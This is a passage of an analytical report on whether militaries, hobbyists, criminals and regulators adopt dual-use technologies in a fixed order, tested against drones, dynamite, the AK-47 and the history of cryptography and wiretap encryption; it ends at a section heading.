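# Which actors adopt dual-use technologies first, and whether generative AI follows the same order

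## The claimed order and how it can be tested

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve war, crime or repression. Examples include encryption, which protects both bank transfers and spies' messages, and small drones, which can film weddings or drop explosives. Many people believe that different groups take up such technologies in a fixed order: militaries first, then hobbyists, then criminals, and regulators last. If they are right, a government that saw hobbyists using a new tool could expect criminals to use it next and would know that it still had time to write a rule. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images, sound or video on request, is the newest technology that might follow this order.

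Few people state the claimed order precisely enough to test it. A test requires deciding who counts as a hobbyist or a military and how much use counts as adoption, and those decisions can change the result.

### What counts as dual use

The term "dual-use" comes from export control law, which lets a government require a licence before certain goods leave the country. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's 2021 regulation, applies the term to items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, which opens the US export rules, defines it more widely, as covering items with civil uses that can also be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

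Kanetake explains in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that export-control lawyers call something "dual-use" only if it has both civil and military uses. In a broader sense, almost anything has two uses. Kanetake's example is a golf club, which can be sports equipment or a bludgeon. An ordinary computer meets the lawyers' definition because a clandestine weapons programme could simulate nuclear reactions on it instead of testing a device.

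That pair is too narrow for a question about criminals. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts definitions based on an item's properties with those based on its users and their purposes. The US National Academy of Sciences took the second approach in 2004, when it described technologies that serve human betterment or bioterrorism depending on who uses them. European law has also extended beyond military uses, and exporters now need authorisation for cybersurveillance items that buyers are likely to use for internal repression. This report therefore uses the broad wording "war, crime or repression".

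Facial recognition is an everyday example of a dual-use technology. People unlock their phones with it and banks verify customers with it, while police in the United Kingdom use it to compare live footage of crowds with a list of suspects. *The Militarization of Technology*, a 2025 paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses facial recognition to show how the line between civilian technology and military equipment is blurring.

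### Three beliefs behind the order

The "militaries first" part assumes that military inventions spread from militaries to other users. In the preface to the volume that Harris edited, Robert Rosner describes a "trickle-down" course in which what counts as high precision today later becomes ordinary. His main example is computing, where a cheap laptop with free software now far outperforms the machines of the Manhattan Project. Scientific American applied the same reasoning to military drones, predicting that hostile nations and terrorists would eventually get them and arguing that expecting otherwise ignored the history of military technology.

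This describes the Cold War reasonably well but fits the present less well. SIPRI reports a general consensus that the flow has reversed since the 1990s, from "spin-off", in which civilians later use what defence companies develop, to "spin-in", in which arms manufacturers take up civilian technology. Defence research budgets fell after the Cold War while civilian ones grew, and civilian firms and universities came to lead in cloud computing, semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Facial recognition went through both phases. The US government supported the early work for security and policing, but most of the key advances since the 2000s have come from the civilian sector. Civilians were sometimes ahead in the older period too. USNI Blog's *time for you to learn a new law, “Wright's Law”* notes that in the 1930s, when most air forces still flew canvas-covered biplanes, civilian air racers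 were already experimenting with aluminium and very large engines.

The second belief, that criminals are early adopters, owes much to Marc Goodman, a former Los Angeles police investigator who later worked with Interpol. Goodman said in Brandeis University's *Next-Generation Breaking and Entering* that criminals are "very much early adopters of technology", and the publisher of Goodman's *Future Crimes* (2015) describes them as often the earliest adopters of all. One chapter is titled "Moore's Outlaws", a play on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The NZ Herald, reporting on a talk at a 2019 technology summit, explains the idea as the claim that criminal use of new technology also grows exponentially.

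Whether criminals adopt technology early depends on whom they are compared with. Goodman formed his view in a police department where, in 1995, knowing how to run a spell check put an investigator among the technical elite. Criminals who were ahead of that department could still be behind an army. The NZ Herald also asserts that the first commercial use of drones was to smuggle drugs across borders and over prison walls. Even if that is right, the word "commercial" excludes armed forces and hobbyists, so the claim compares criminals only with legitimate businesses. The same article reports that an expert panel hosted by the Canadian government reached the opposite conclusion. The panel thought criminals "generally backwards in their choices of techniques" and named the police and other state agencies as the real pioneers in communications technology. Anecdotes will not settle this, because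 newspapers report striking early crimes but not the years in which criminals ignored a technology.

The third belief is that law lags behind technology. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, and Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, divides it into two parts. First, many statutes are written for a static world, so they go out of date. Second, the institutions that could update them are getting slower. Legislatures tend to act on an issue only in rare windows, often after a disaster. Agencies must justify each rule with more and more analysis, and courts follow precedent by design. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court complained that it was judging conduct six years old in an industry where six years "seems like an eternity".

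In 1980, David Collingridge described a different difficulty, which would affect even a fast regulator. People can change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harms it will cause. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). The Collingridge dilemma is therefore a legitimate reason for regulators to wait, unlike the pacing problem, which is mostly an excuse.

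Neither idea implies that regulators arrive last. In one of Marchant's own examples, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals in 1958. Scientists soon learned that almost every food contains traces of some potential carcinogen, yet Congress did not revise the rule until 1996. A regulator can therefore be among the first to act and still lag badly in updating its rules. Some have also long suspected that the theme of regulatory lag is overdone. In *Technology and History* (1986), the historian Melvin Kranzberg called the idea that technology has outrun human control an intellectual cliché, although that idea is broader than the claim that rulemaking is slow.

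### A composite that no one source states

No published source appears to set out all four steps. The closest is a sentence in *Why It's Important to Publish the NSA Programs*, where the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) writes that the secret techniques of the US National Security Agency (NSA), a signals-intelligence service, later become doctoral theses and then tools for cybercrime. His sequence starts with an intelligence service, has academics instead of hobbyists, and stops before regulators.

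Three weeks later, Schneier described nearly the reverse order in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*. He argues that dissidents, criminals and other loosely organised groups pick up new technologies quickly, while governments and large companies adopt them later but gain more, because they have more power to magnify. When commerce moved online, cybercriminals followed at once and the police took a decade to catch up, a delay Schneier calls a "security gap". The two essays are compatible if the first is about techniques that take a huge secret research budget to invent and the second is about a network that anyone could join. But the order would then depend on the technology, which contradicts the claim of a fixed order.

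The four-step order combines claims that fit together poorly. If criminals are literally "often the earliest" adopters, they come before militaries. The step from hobbyists to criminals has the weakest support. Jay Watkins, reviewing Goodman's *Future Crimes* (2015) for a CIA journal, relays the view that criminals and foreign intelligence services are often steps ahead of consumers.

### Who the actors are

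Militaries are a country's armed forces and the ministries and contractors that work for them. Hobbyists are private people who use a technology out of interest, without pay or institutional backing. Criminals use it to break the law, mostly for money. Regulators are the legislatures, agencies and courts that make binding rules, and they "adopt" a technology only by making a rule about it. Police forces don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They enforce rules and use technologies themselves, but learning to trace online fraud, for example, is not regulation, so the decade of police catch-up that Schneier describes can't be used to date adoption by regulators.

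The order leaves out at least four important groups: firms, academics, intelligence services and terrorists. Firms are the most serious omission. When a company invents a product and sells it to everyone, all four named classes are its customers or followers, so even the earliest of them adopts the product after the company. Academics are in the middle of Schneier's sequence. Terrorists have political aims and different needs from people who steal for a living, so a terrorist's first use of a technology should not count as the date criminals adopted it.

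Intelligence services are the hardest group to classify. The NSA is part of the US Department of Defense, and counting it as military may make the military's adoption date years earlier. Harris notes similar blurring in research on defences against biological weapons, which a government agency may fund and a private laboratory carry out. Dating the omitted groups' adoption separately at least makes such choices visible.

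### First use, routine use and regulatory action

First use is the earliest documented use of a technology by any member of a class for its own purposes. Routine use begins when use within the class is repeated, organised and no longer experimental. *Window of Opportunity* (Knapp, 2014), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, draws on two older ideas that help to separate the two. The economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention, the first development of an idea, from innovation, its successful commercial application. The sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. A first-use date may reflect only one unusual innovator. A routine-use date is a better guide to harm, because the social effects of inventions "come only after widespread use", as an American government committee observed in 1937 (quoted in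 Knapp, 2014).

Drones show how much the order depends on what counts as adoption. Brookings' *The Predator Comes Home* traces unmanned systems in war to remote-controlled German torpedo boats in the First World War, so the military probably came first if adoption means first use. Routine military use came much later, since US forces entered Afghanistan in 2001 with only a handful of unmanned aircraft. By 2012 the US military had more than 7,500, according to The Washington Times (2012), and hobbyists were flying roughly twice as many. If adoption means having 10,000 aircraft in service, hobbyists got there before the US military did. This count is crude because it treats a toy and a Predator as equals, but it may be the better measure for questions about crowded airspace.

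For regulators, the threshold is the first binding rule aimed specifically at a technology. General rules do not count, because they would put regulators first almost everywhere. For example, in 2011 scientists announced that they had made strains of bird flu that spread easily among mammals. Kanetake recounts that the Dutch government required an export licence before the researchers could send their manuscripts to an American journal, and that it did so under a general European regulation from 2009. Effective enforcement is not required either, because regulators might then never appear in the order at all. Some cases remain doubtful under this definition. SIPRI, in a 2026 backgrounder, finds that many states are unsure how existing export controls apply to AI models.

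All these dates mark the earliest documented use, which may come well after the earliest real use. Hobbyists publish what they do and legislatures print their statutes, but soldiers, spies and thieves have reasons to keep quiet, so the dates will usually make these secretive classes look like later adopters than they were.

### Six claims in one

An order of four classes implies six claims, one for each pair, about which class adopts first. Evidence can refute one claim without refuting others, so testing each pair is more informative than judging the whole sequence true or false. Ignoring ties, four classes can adopt a technology in 24 orders, only one of which satisfies all six claims.

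| Claimed pair | Main support for it | Fewest other pairs that must reverse with it |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries before hobbyists | Trickle-down from military research | 0 |
| Militaries before criminals | Trickle-down; Schneier on NSA techniques | 1 |
| Militaries before regulators | The pacing problem, by extension | 2 |
| Hobbyists before criminals | Little; Schneier has academics, not hobbyists, before criminals | 0 |
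| Hobbyists before regulators | The pacing problem | 1 |
| Criminals before regulators | Goodman's early adopters; Schneier's security gap | 0 |

The last column follows from simple logic. If two neighbours in the order swap places and nothing else changes, only one claim fails. For example, if criminals adopt a technology before hobbyists, the other five claims can still hold. Reversing the two ends of the order makes more claims fail. If regulators act before militaries, then hobbyists must come either before militaries or after regulators, and each possibility contradicts another claim. The same is true of criminals, so at least three of the six claims fail.

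The order of some pairs will remain undecided because the dates are too uncertain or because neither class has any confirmed use. A class with no confirmed use so far is a missing adopter. If hobbyists have adopted a technology and criminals are missing adopters, hobbyists came first, barring hidden use, but the lack of confirmed criminal use is poor evidence that criminals adopt third.

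## Price, skill, motive and law as causes of the order

The date when a group could first have obtained a technology is a poor guide to when it adopted it, because years can pass between the two. In *Double or Nothing?*, Montgomery (2020) distinguishes acquiring an invention, whether by buying, begging, stealing or copying, from fitting it into existing equipment and habits. The second step often fails because the new owner lacks money, expertise or a flexible organisation. Written instructions are also easier to pass on than the unwritten skill of the people who made the technology work.

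Researchers have studied the second step separately for armed forces, terrorists and online criminals. Their terms differ, but they mostly describe benefits and drawbacks, so a single rule can combine their accounts.

### Money and organisation in armed forces

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some new ways of fighting spread quickly among states and others hardly spread at all. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) describes two requirements that an armed force must meet. The financial requirement depends on the unit price and on whether civilians also buy the technology. Nineteenth-century merchants wanted to ship goods fast, so companies built dense railway networks around the world, and no army could keep an advantage in moving troops by rail. Stealth technology has no civilian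 customers and spreads slowly.

A technology is organisationally hard to adopt when it changes what a force regards as its main job, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its commanders were committed to battleships and wanted the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and were the first to use the carrier as a mobile airfield, which changed naval war.

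Expensive technologies are not always the hardest for an organisation to adopt. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book of that name, describes nuclear weapons as enormously expensive but organisationally easy to adopt. Suicide bombing needs little money, but a low price is not enough, because a group must also be willing to lose trained members and abandon methods that have served it well. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did.

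A critic reviewing the book in the *Yale Review of International Studies* objects that Horowitz's theory covers only what states can do and neglects what they want. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea gave up its programme once the United States promised it nuclear protection. The critic also thinks Horowitz poorly defines "organisational capital", his term for the capacity to change. Horowitz measures it partly by an organisation's age, assuming that old organisations are rigid, but an organisation may have lasted because it adapts well. Other critics, writing for H-Diplo, think a terrorist group's size is a better measure than its age.

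If researchers infer that an army was flexible from the fact that it adopted a weapon, the theory will fit every case afterwards and so can't predict any. They can avoid this by identifying the organisational obstacle before looking up the adoption date. The theory then extends beyond armies. Hobbyists have little money but almost no organisation to disrupt, so they should adopt early whenever the price is low.

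### Closed and open innovation

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions by who can get the technology. In a closed revolution, scientific or military elites can restrict access because the technology needs a lot of capital, is hard to develop and is protected by official secrecy. Nuclear weapons and radar are examples. In an open revolution, anybody can buy the technology and find new uses for it. Users then divide into professionals, "prosumers" (consumers with near-professional equipment), hobbyists and ordinary consumers, rather than into civilian and military.

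Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) discussed Cronin's book *Power to the People* with its author in *Roundtable XII-14*. Randall Law, a historian, observes there that most earlier writers on terrorism and technology emphasised battlefield weapons trickling down to terrorists, the assumption behind "militaries first". Dynamite is Cronin's main counterexample. Alfred Nobel meant it for industry, and mines and railways bought it in quantity. It was too unstable and shattered too violently for the long-range artillery that armies wanted. Anarchists and revolutionaries meanwhile worked out how to make small bombs with it, and in 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II. Imitators sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that industry relied on.

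Cronin's team counted 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020). The bombings took place in 52 countries, according to Matthew Ormsbee's review, *Power to the People* (Air University Press). The pattern fits the idea that bombers used the explosives they could get. But the factories were near mines, railways and industrial cities, which also had angry workers and newspapers that reported explosions. If most people in the affected countries lived within 150 miles of a factory, most bombings would have happened there even if access to explosives made no difference.

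The dynamite case shows that a lethal technology can reach violent private groups without first passing through an army. It does not show that the claimed order is reversed in general, because it concerns terrorists and not criminals. Terrorists were also ahead of armies only in small bombs, and not necessarily in other uses of dynamite, such as demolition by military engineers.

The AK-47 rifle, Cronin's other long case study, shows that a technology can start closed and become open. The Soviet Union adopted the rifle in 1948 and at first kept it even from its allies, including North Korea during the Korean War. Nikita Khrushchev later used it to win influence abroad and earn money, and within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were all making it. Insurgents got the rifle after soldiers did, as the trickle-down view predicts, but they had to wait more for a political decision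 than for a fall in price.

Cronin's reviewers did not dispute the bombing count, but Deborah Avant, a political scientist, asked why the book concentrated on dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not, for example, on other small arms. Cronin replied that the book was never meant to be a random sample of lethal technologies, and that it also examines explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. This is only a partial answer, because two great successes can show how a weapon spread but not how often an accessible technology interests no violent group.

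Another of Avant's objections matters more for the order of adoption. Cronin lists the traits that violent groups look for in a weapon, including low price, ease of use, portability and usefulness in many settings. Avant points out that almost all of these traits also attract people with harmless purposes. If so, the list helps predict that a technology will spread widely but is little help in predicting who will get it first.

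Ormsbee thinks it is a significant leap to reason from an explosive and an assault rifle to social media and 3D printers, which are not inherently lethal. This objection is convincing when people must adapt a technology elaborately to do harm with it, but less so when the question is only how fast ordinary people can buy it.

Jennifer Spindel, another political scientist in the roundtable, adds a difference that Cronin's two categories miss, which is whether a maker can track its product after selling it. Nobel had no way of knowing who used dynamite, whereas some drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch. A company can therefore sell a product to anyone and still track it. The developer of a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's own servers, can also ban users.

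### Criminals as underfunded start-ups

Criminals need a technology to pay. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, set out the framework as six stages. The theft of online banking passwords can illustrate them:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Many people have to bank online.
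2. Barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, keep most would-be thieves out.
3. Paths to scale allow a scheme to grow beyond a few victims, for instance when specialists sell ready-made services to the less skilled.
4. Bottlenecks hold growth back. Thieves may steal more passwords than they can turn into cash.
5. Weak defenders leave the scheme alone, because banks and police are absent, slow or frustrated.
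6. Saturation sets a limit, as too many thieves compete for the same victims.

First use depends on the first two stages, and routine use depends on the next three. A crime can stay between first and routine use for years. The framework has no timescale, so it can explain why criminals are waiting but not how long they will wait.

A gang differs from a legitimate start-up mainly in its funding. It has no venture capital and must pay for new tools out of its profits. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, the researchers behind the framework compared this to running a technology company "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hughes and colleagues add that the cybercrime underground has hardly any capacity for research. Academics, security firms and government agencies discover new classes of software vulnerability, while criminals excel at adapting mature,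 legitimate products. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that criminals are often the earliest adopters.

Criminals once depended less on others. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small groups of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks, partly to see whether they could. The hobbyist and the criminal were often the same person, so we cannot say which group came first.

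### A rule for adoption

These accounts fit a simple rule. An actor adopts a technology once

**benefit > price + cost of skill + legal and organisational cost**

The benefit term represents motive, which is whatever the actor wants, such as victory, profit or fun. The skill term includes training, hiring and failed attempts. The legal and organisational term covers licences, the risk of punishment, and the paperwork and internal resistance that Horowitz describes. Any one term can determine whether an actor adopts a technology. Armies could easily afford dynamite, but it was of little use in their artillery. ETA could afford suicide bombing, but the organisational obstacles were too great.

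Law affects the actors unequally. A licence requirement may completely deter a hobbyist but barely affect a criminal who already risks prison. Law can still reach criminals and terrorists by cutting off supply. Hammes writes that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which failed to regulate, bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Europe and the United States differed in much besides their explosives laws. Even strict controls may only delay adoption. Montgomery notes that North Korea developed nuclear weapons despite being a prime target of export controls, though it took 20 to 25 years.

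The rule applies differently to regulators, because they don't buy the technology and its price hardly matters to them. They weigh the harm or embarrassment that a regulation might prevent against the work of agreeing on one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A device costs 1,000,000 when it first appears, and its price halves every two years. An army will pay up to 1,000,000 for it, a criminal up to 5,000 and a hobbyist up to 1,000. Each limit is the actor's benefit from the device minus the costs of skill, law and organisation.

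The army buys at once. The criminal and the hobbyist wait 2 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ limit) years, where the logarithm is the number of times the price must halve. The price must fall 200-fold for the criminal, which takes 7.6 halvings, or 15.3 years, and 1,000-fold for the hobbyist, which takes almost ten halvings, or 19.9 years.

A falling price puts the army first, as in the claimed order, but puts the criminal before the hobbyist. The order of those two depends entirely on who will pay more. A hobbyist willing to spend 10,000 would buy in year 13.3, two years before the criminal, and one rich enthusiast is enough to set the first-use date for all hobbyists. How fast the price falls doesn't affect the order. If the price halved every year, each wait would be half as long.

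Now suppose that the technology is nearly free on its first day. The army's budget no longer gives it a head start, and only the delays caused by skill and permission matter. Say the hobbyist needs a week to learn the technology, the criminal needs six months to find a way to make money from it, and the army needs two years for security checks, contracts and training. Say also that a legislature takes five years to pass a rule, whatever the technology costs.

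| Actor | Most it will pay | Year of adoption if the price halves every two years | Year of adoption if nearly free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Legislature | Does not buy | 5 | 5 |
| Criminal | 5,000 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Hobbyist | 1,000 | 19.9 | 0.02 |

When the device is nearly free instead of expensive, the army drops from first to third and the hobbyist rises from last to first. The legislature works at the same speed in every case but falls from second to last, so regulators may look slow partly because the technology they regulate is cheap. Adding the delays from the nearly free case would not change the order in the falling-price case.

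The five-year assumption is generous, since few legislatures would regulate a device that only armies own. A legislature that waits for private people to cause harm with the device will always act after at least some of them already have one.

### Predictions for closed and open technologies

Horowitz's theory is mainly about states, Cronin's about violent groups, and the framework of Anderson and colleagues about online crime, so some of these predictions fall outside the original subject of the theory they are based on.

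| Account | Closed technology | Open technology |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity | Rich armed forces come first, unless the change disrupts them too much | It spreads fast, and flexible newcomers can overtake established armed forces |
| Closed and open innovation | State elites come first, and others wait until the state shares the technology or loses control of it | Firms, hobbyists and consumers come early, and violent groups can overtake armies |
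| Criminal entrepreneurship | Criminals are late or missing, because the preconditions do not exist | Criminals follow legitimate users, once the technology pays |
| Adoption rule | Access and willingness to pay set the order | Delays from skill and permission set the order |

All four accounts are compatible with militaries adopting closed technologies before hobbyists and criminals do, but none implies that militaries reliably adopt open ones first. The entrepreneurship account best supports the view that hobbyists adopt before criminals, though only for open technologies, because hobbyists are among the legitimate users whom criminals follow.

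None of the three published theories is meant to explain when regulators act. A government that develops a closed technology usually also makes it secret, and a secrecy order covering a particular device is a binding rule aimed at a technology. Regulators would then act at about the same time as the military and well before hobbyists or criminals, so "regulators last" would be false in exactly the cases where "militaries first" is true.

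Cronin's distinction also risks being circular. If "closed" means that elites control access, elites come first by definition. A fair test has to classify each technology by its cost, difficulty and legal status when it appeared, without looking at who went on to use it. It also has to allow for later changes in status, as happened with the AK-47.

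## Cryptography and the effect of state secrecy

Armies have written in code since antiquity; Julius Caesar, for example, used a letter-shift cipher. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance, so somebody had to carry keys or codebooks to every embassy, ship and regiment.

Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key in advance. Each user has two mathematically linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read.

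For twenty years, the accepted history of this method wrongly put academics first, and nobody outside a few government offices could have known of the error.

### An invention made twice

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical version named after their initials. It relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but can't, in practice, recover them from the product. According to NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, the ideas Diffie and Hellman introduced underlie most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

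In December 1997, the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that three of its employees had developed public-key cryptography before its public inventors. James Ellis argued in 1970 that "non-secret encryption" was possible. Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman technique in 1974. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis was inspired by a Bell Telephone researcher's idea from the Second World War. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line, so an eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because they had made it. If the receiver could take part in the encryption, the two sides might not need to share a secret beforehand.

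Ellis, Cocks and Williamson worked in a part of GCHQ whose main job, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, was to supply secure codes to the government and armed forces. It is therefore reasonable to count them with the military, although they were civilians in an intelligence agency.

The announcement improved GCHQ's reputation, but not everyone believed it. A website that reprinted an extract from Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, also directed readers to Ross Anderson's doubts. The evidence for GCHQ's claim is now fairly strong. Diffie accepted that the two groups had made the discovery in parallel, and in 2016 GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 (described in The Aperiodical). But the documents all come from GCHQ's archive, so outsiders still have to trust the agency about the dates.

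However, no public record shows that GCHQ equipped anyone with public-key encryption in the 1970s. The earliest well-documented military use is the STU-III, a secure desk telephone that America's NSA introduced in 1987 for officials, officers and defence contractors. It used public-key methods to set up the keys for each call. If adoption means use, the military came after academics but before hobbyists.

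GCHQ's secrecy hid the first inventors for 27 years but barely delayed anybody else. Diffie and Hellman published six years after Ellis's first papers and two years after Williamson's discovery. In Cronin's terms, the method was an open technology that happened to start inside a closed institution. It needed a few good mathematicians, whom universities had in plenty, and no rare materials or costly machinery.

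Historians writing in 1996 could not have spotted their mistake. The three employees could not publish, and GCHQ sold no product that might have revealed the method. After Diffie and Hellman made the idea public, the agency stayed silent for another 21 years, until a new government favoured openness. When a secretive organisation discloses something may therefore depend more on politics than on technology. The dating of AI misuse is similarly uncertain, though the delays are shorter.

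### Export rules and PGP

In 1954, after a world war in which codebreaking had been very valuable, the US government put cryptographic equipment on its Munitions List and so required a license to export it. Officials were thinking of cipher machines for armies and embassies, but they defined the equipment by its purpose rather than its method. The rule therefore also applied to later inventions, including public-key encryption, which Ellis proposed 16 years later, and encryption software for home computers.

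This early rule went out of date. Few people minded it while governments were almost the only buyers of strong encryption. That changed in June 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer and peace activist, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt e-mail with public-key methods. Zimmermann had hurried to finish it because the US Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to give the government access to people's messages. The prospect of regulation made hobbyists adopt the technology sooner.

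Copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The case ended without an indictment, as Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* notes. By then there was an obvious gap in the controls, which did not cover printed books. *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997) describes how dozens of volunteers scanned the printed source code of a later version of PGP, which then appeared on a server in Norway.

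Governments had reasons both to spread encryption and to restrict it. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, calls these opposing functions code making and code breaking. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, was meant to serve both. It would have given telephones strong encryption, but government agencies would have held copies of the keys and released them to investigators with legal authority. Clipper does not count as regulatory action here because manufacturers did not have to use it. Few customers wanted the chip, a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the system in 1994, and the administration abandoned it.

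Britain's GCHQ had secretly invented public-key encryption. Before the 1997 election, it was pressing the government to outlaw the method unless the agency held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors because of export controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the looser controls on dual-use goods, and in January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a single review. The claimed order does not account for regulators who act early and then partly withdraw.

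### Smugglers with better codes than governments

Criminals used codes long before public-key methods existed. During Prohibition in the United States, alcohol smugglers directed their ships by radio. The Coast Guard set up a secret listening station in New York in 1925 and intercepted its first smuggling message on 4 December of that year, according to *Listening to the Rumrunners* (Mowry, 2014). The ship used a cipher that the Coast Guard could already read.

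By the spring of 1927, the Coast Guard had hundreds of undeciphered messages from smugglers, and the Bureau of Prohibition hired Elizebeth Friedman to work on them. Friedman, who had trained American military codebreakers with her husband William during the First World War, cleared the backlog within two months. On the West Coast, smugglers used only two general systems at a time in 1927 and 1928, but between May 1928 and January 1930 about 25 ships and a few shore stations used nearly fifty. Friedman judged that some of the codes had a complexity "never attempted by any government for its most secret communications".

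This is the best evidence in the history of cryptography for criminals as early adopters, but it calls for some skepticism because Friedman was arguing for a larger codebreaking unit at about this time, and an opponent with brilliant codes helped justify the funding. The codes were also breakable despite their complexity. Friedman and one clerk solved about 12,000 messages between 1928 and 1930, and the NSA credits this work with 650 criminal prosecutions.

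The smugglers could afford skilled operators. One syndicate paid its head of radio operations $10,000 a year, while the Coast Guard's proposed codebreaking office would have cost $14,660 for all seven employees. The benefit far exceeded the cost, since a single shore station in Newark directed nine ships that brought in liquor worth six to seven million dollars a month. Some of the skill may also have come from the armed forces. A Coast Guard officer noticed that operators occasionally followed naval radio procedure and concluded that some of them had served in the Navy or the Coast Guard. If so, people changing jobs brought the expertise directly from the military to criminals, without hobbyists adopting it first.

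### Slow uptake of public-key methods by criminals

Gangs were much slower to adopt PGP. In early 1997 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, surveyed police officers and forensic investigators. The FBI's computer forensics team told them it had encountered encryption in 5–6% of about 2,000 cases in 1996. From this, Denning and Baugh estimated 250 to 500 such cases in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide, growing by 50–100% a year. The estimate is rough, since it applies one agency's rate to the whole world.

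Most of the investigators had not yet seen large organised crime groups use much encryption. Gangs found it laborious and thought they were already fairly safe from the police. Exceptions included the Cali drug cartel, which encrypted telephone calls, and Dutch gangs that hired hackers. The people who installed PGP themselves were mostly computer hackers and child sex offenders with technical skills. Denning had been a prominent supporter of government access to keys, and many people expected the survey to call for tighter controls. Its modest findings are more credible because they did not suit that position.

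Police warnings were more dramatic. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate committee that encryption without a way to recover the keys "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism", as quoted in the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. But his own count of frustrated intercepts was five in 1995 and twelve in 1996. Humanities' *How the Drug War Convinced America to Wiretap the Digital Revolution* (2023) reports that in 1994, while lobbying for a law to make telephone networks easier to tap, Freeh had also cited inflated statistics about "hundreds" of thwarted wiretaps. Mobile phones and services such as call forwarding caused most of the wiretapping problems at that time, which also helps to explain why dealers felt little need for encryption.

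Congress later required prosecutors to report how often encryption appeared in court-ordered wiretaps, starting with the year 2000. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the results. The 2015 counts below come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps with encryption | Share | Not deciphered |
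|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 0.4% | At most 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | At least 4 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26% | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

Encryption was rare in wiretaps for at least fifteen years and then became common. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* was the first to record any wiretap that encryption had made unreadable. The later rise probably came from popular services encrypting messages by default, and had little to do with criminals choosing encryption. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, and other popular services made similar changes. Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997 that many criminals would use whatever encryption came with ordinary products rather than install their own.

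The counts are probably too low. Police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be unreadable, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lacks prosecutors' data on 329 of that year's wiretaps. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise from 0.3% to 30%.

### Phones sold to gangs

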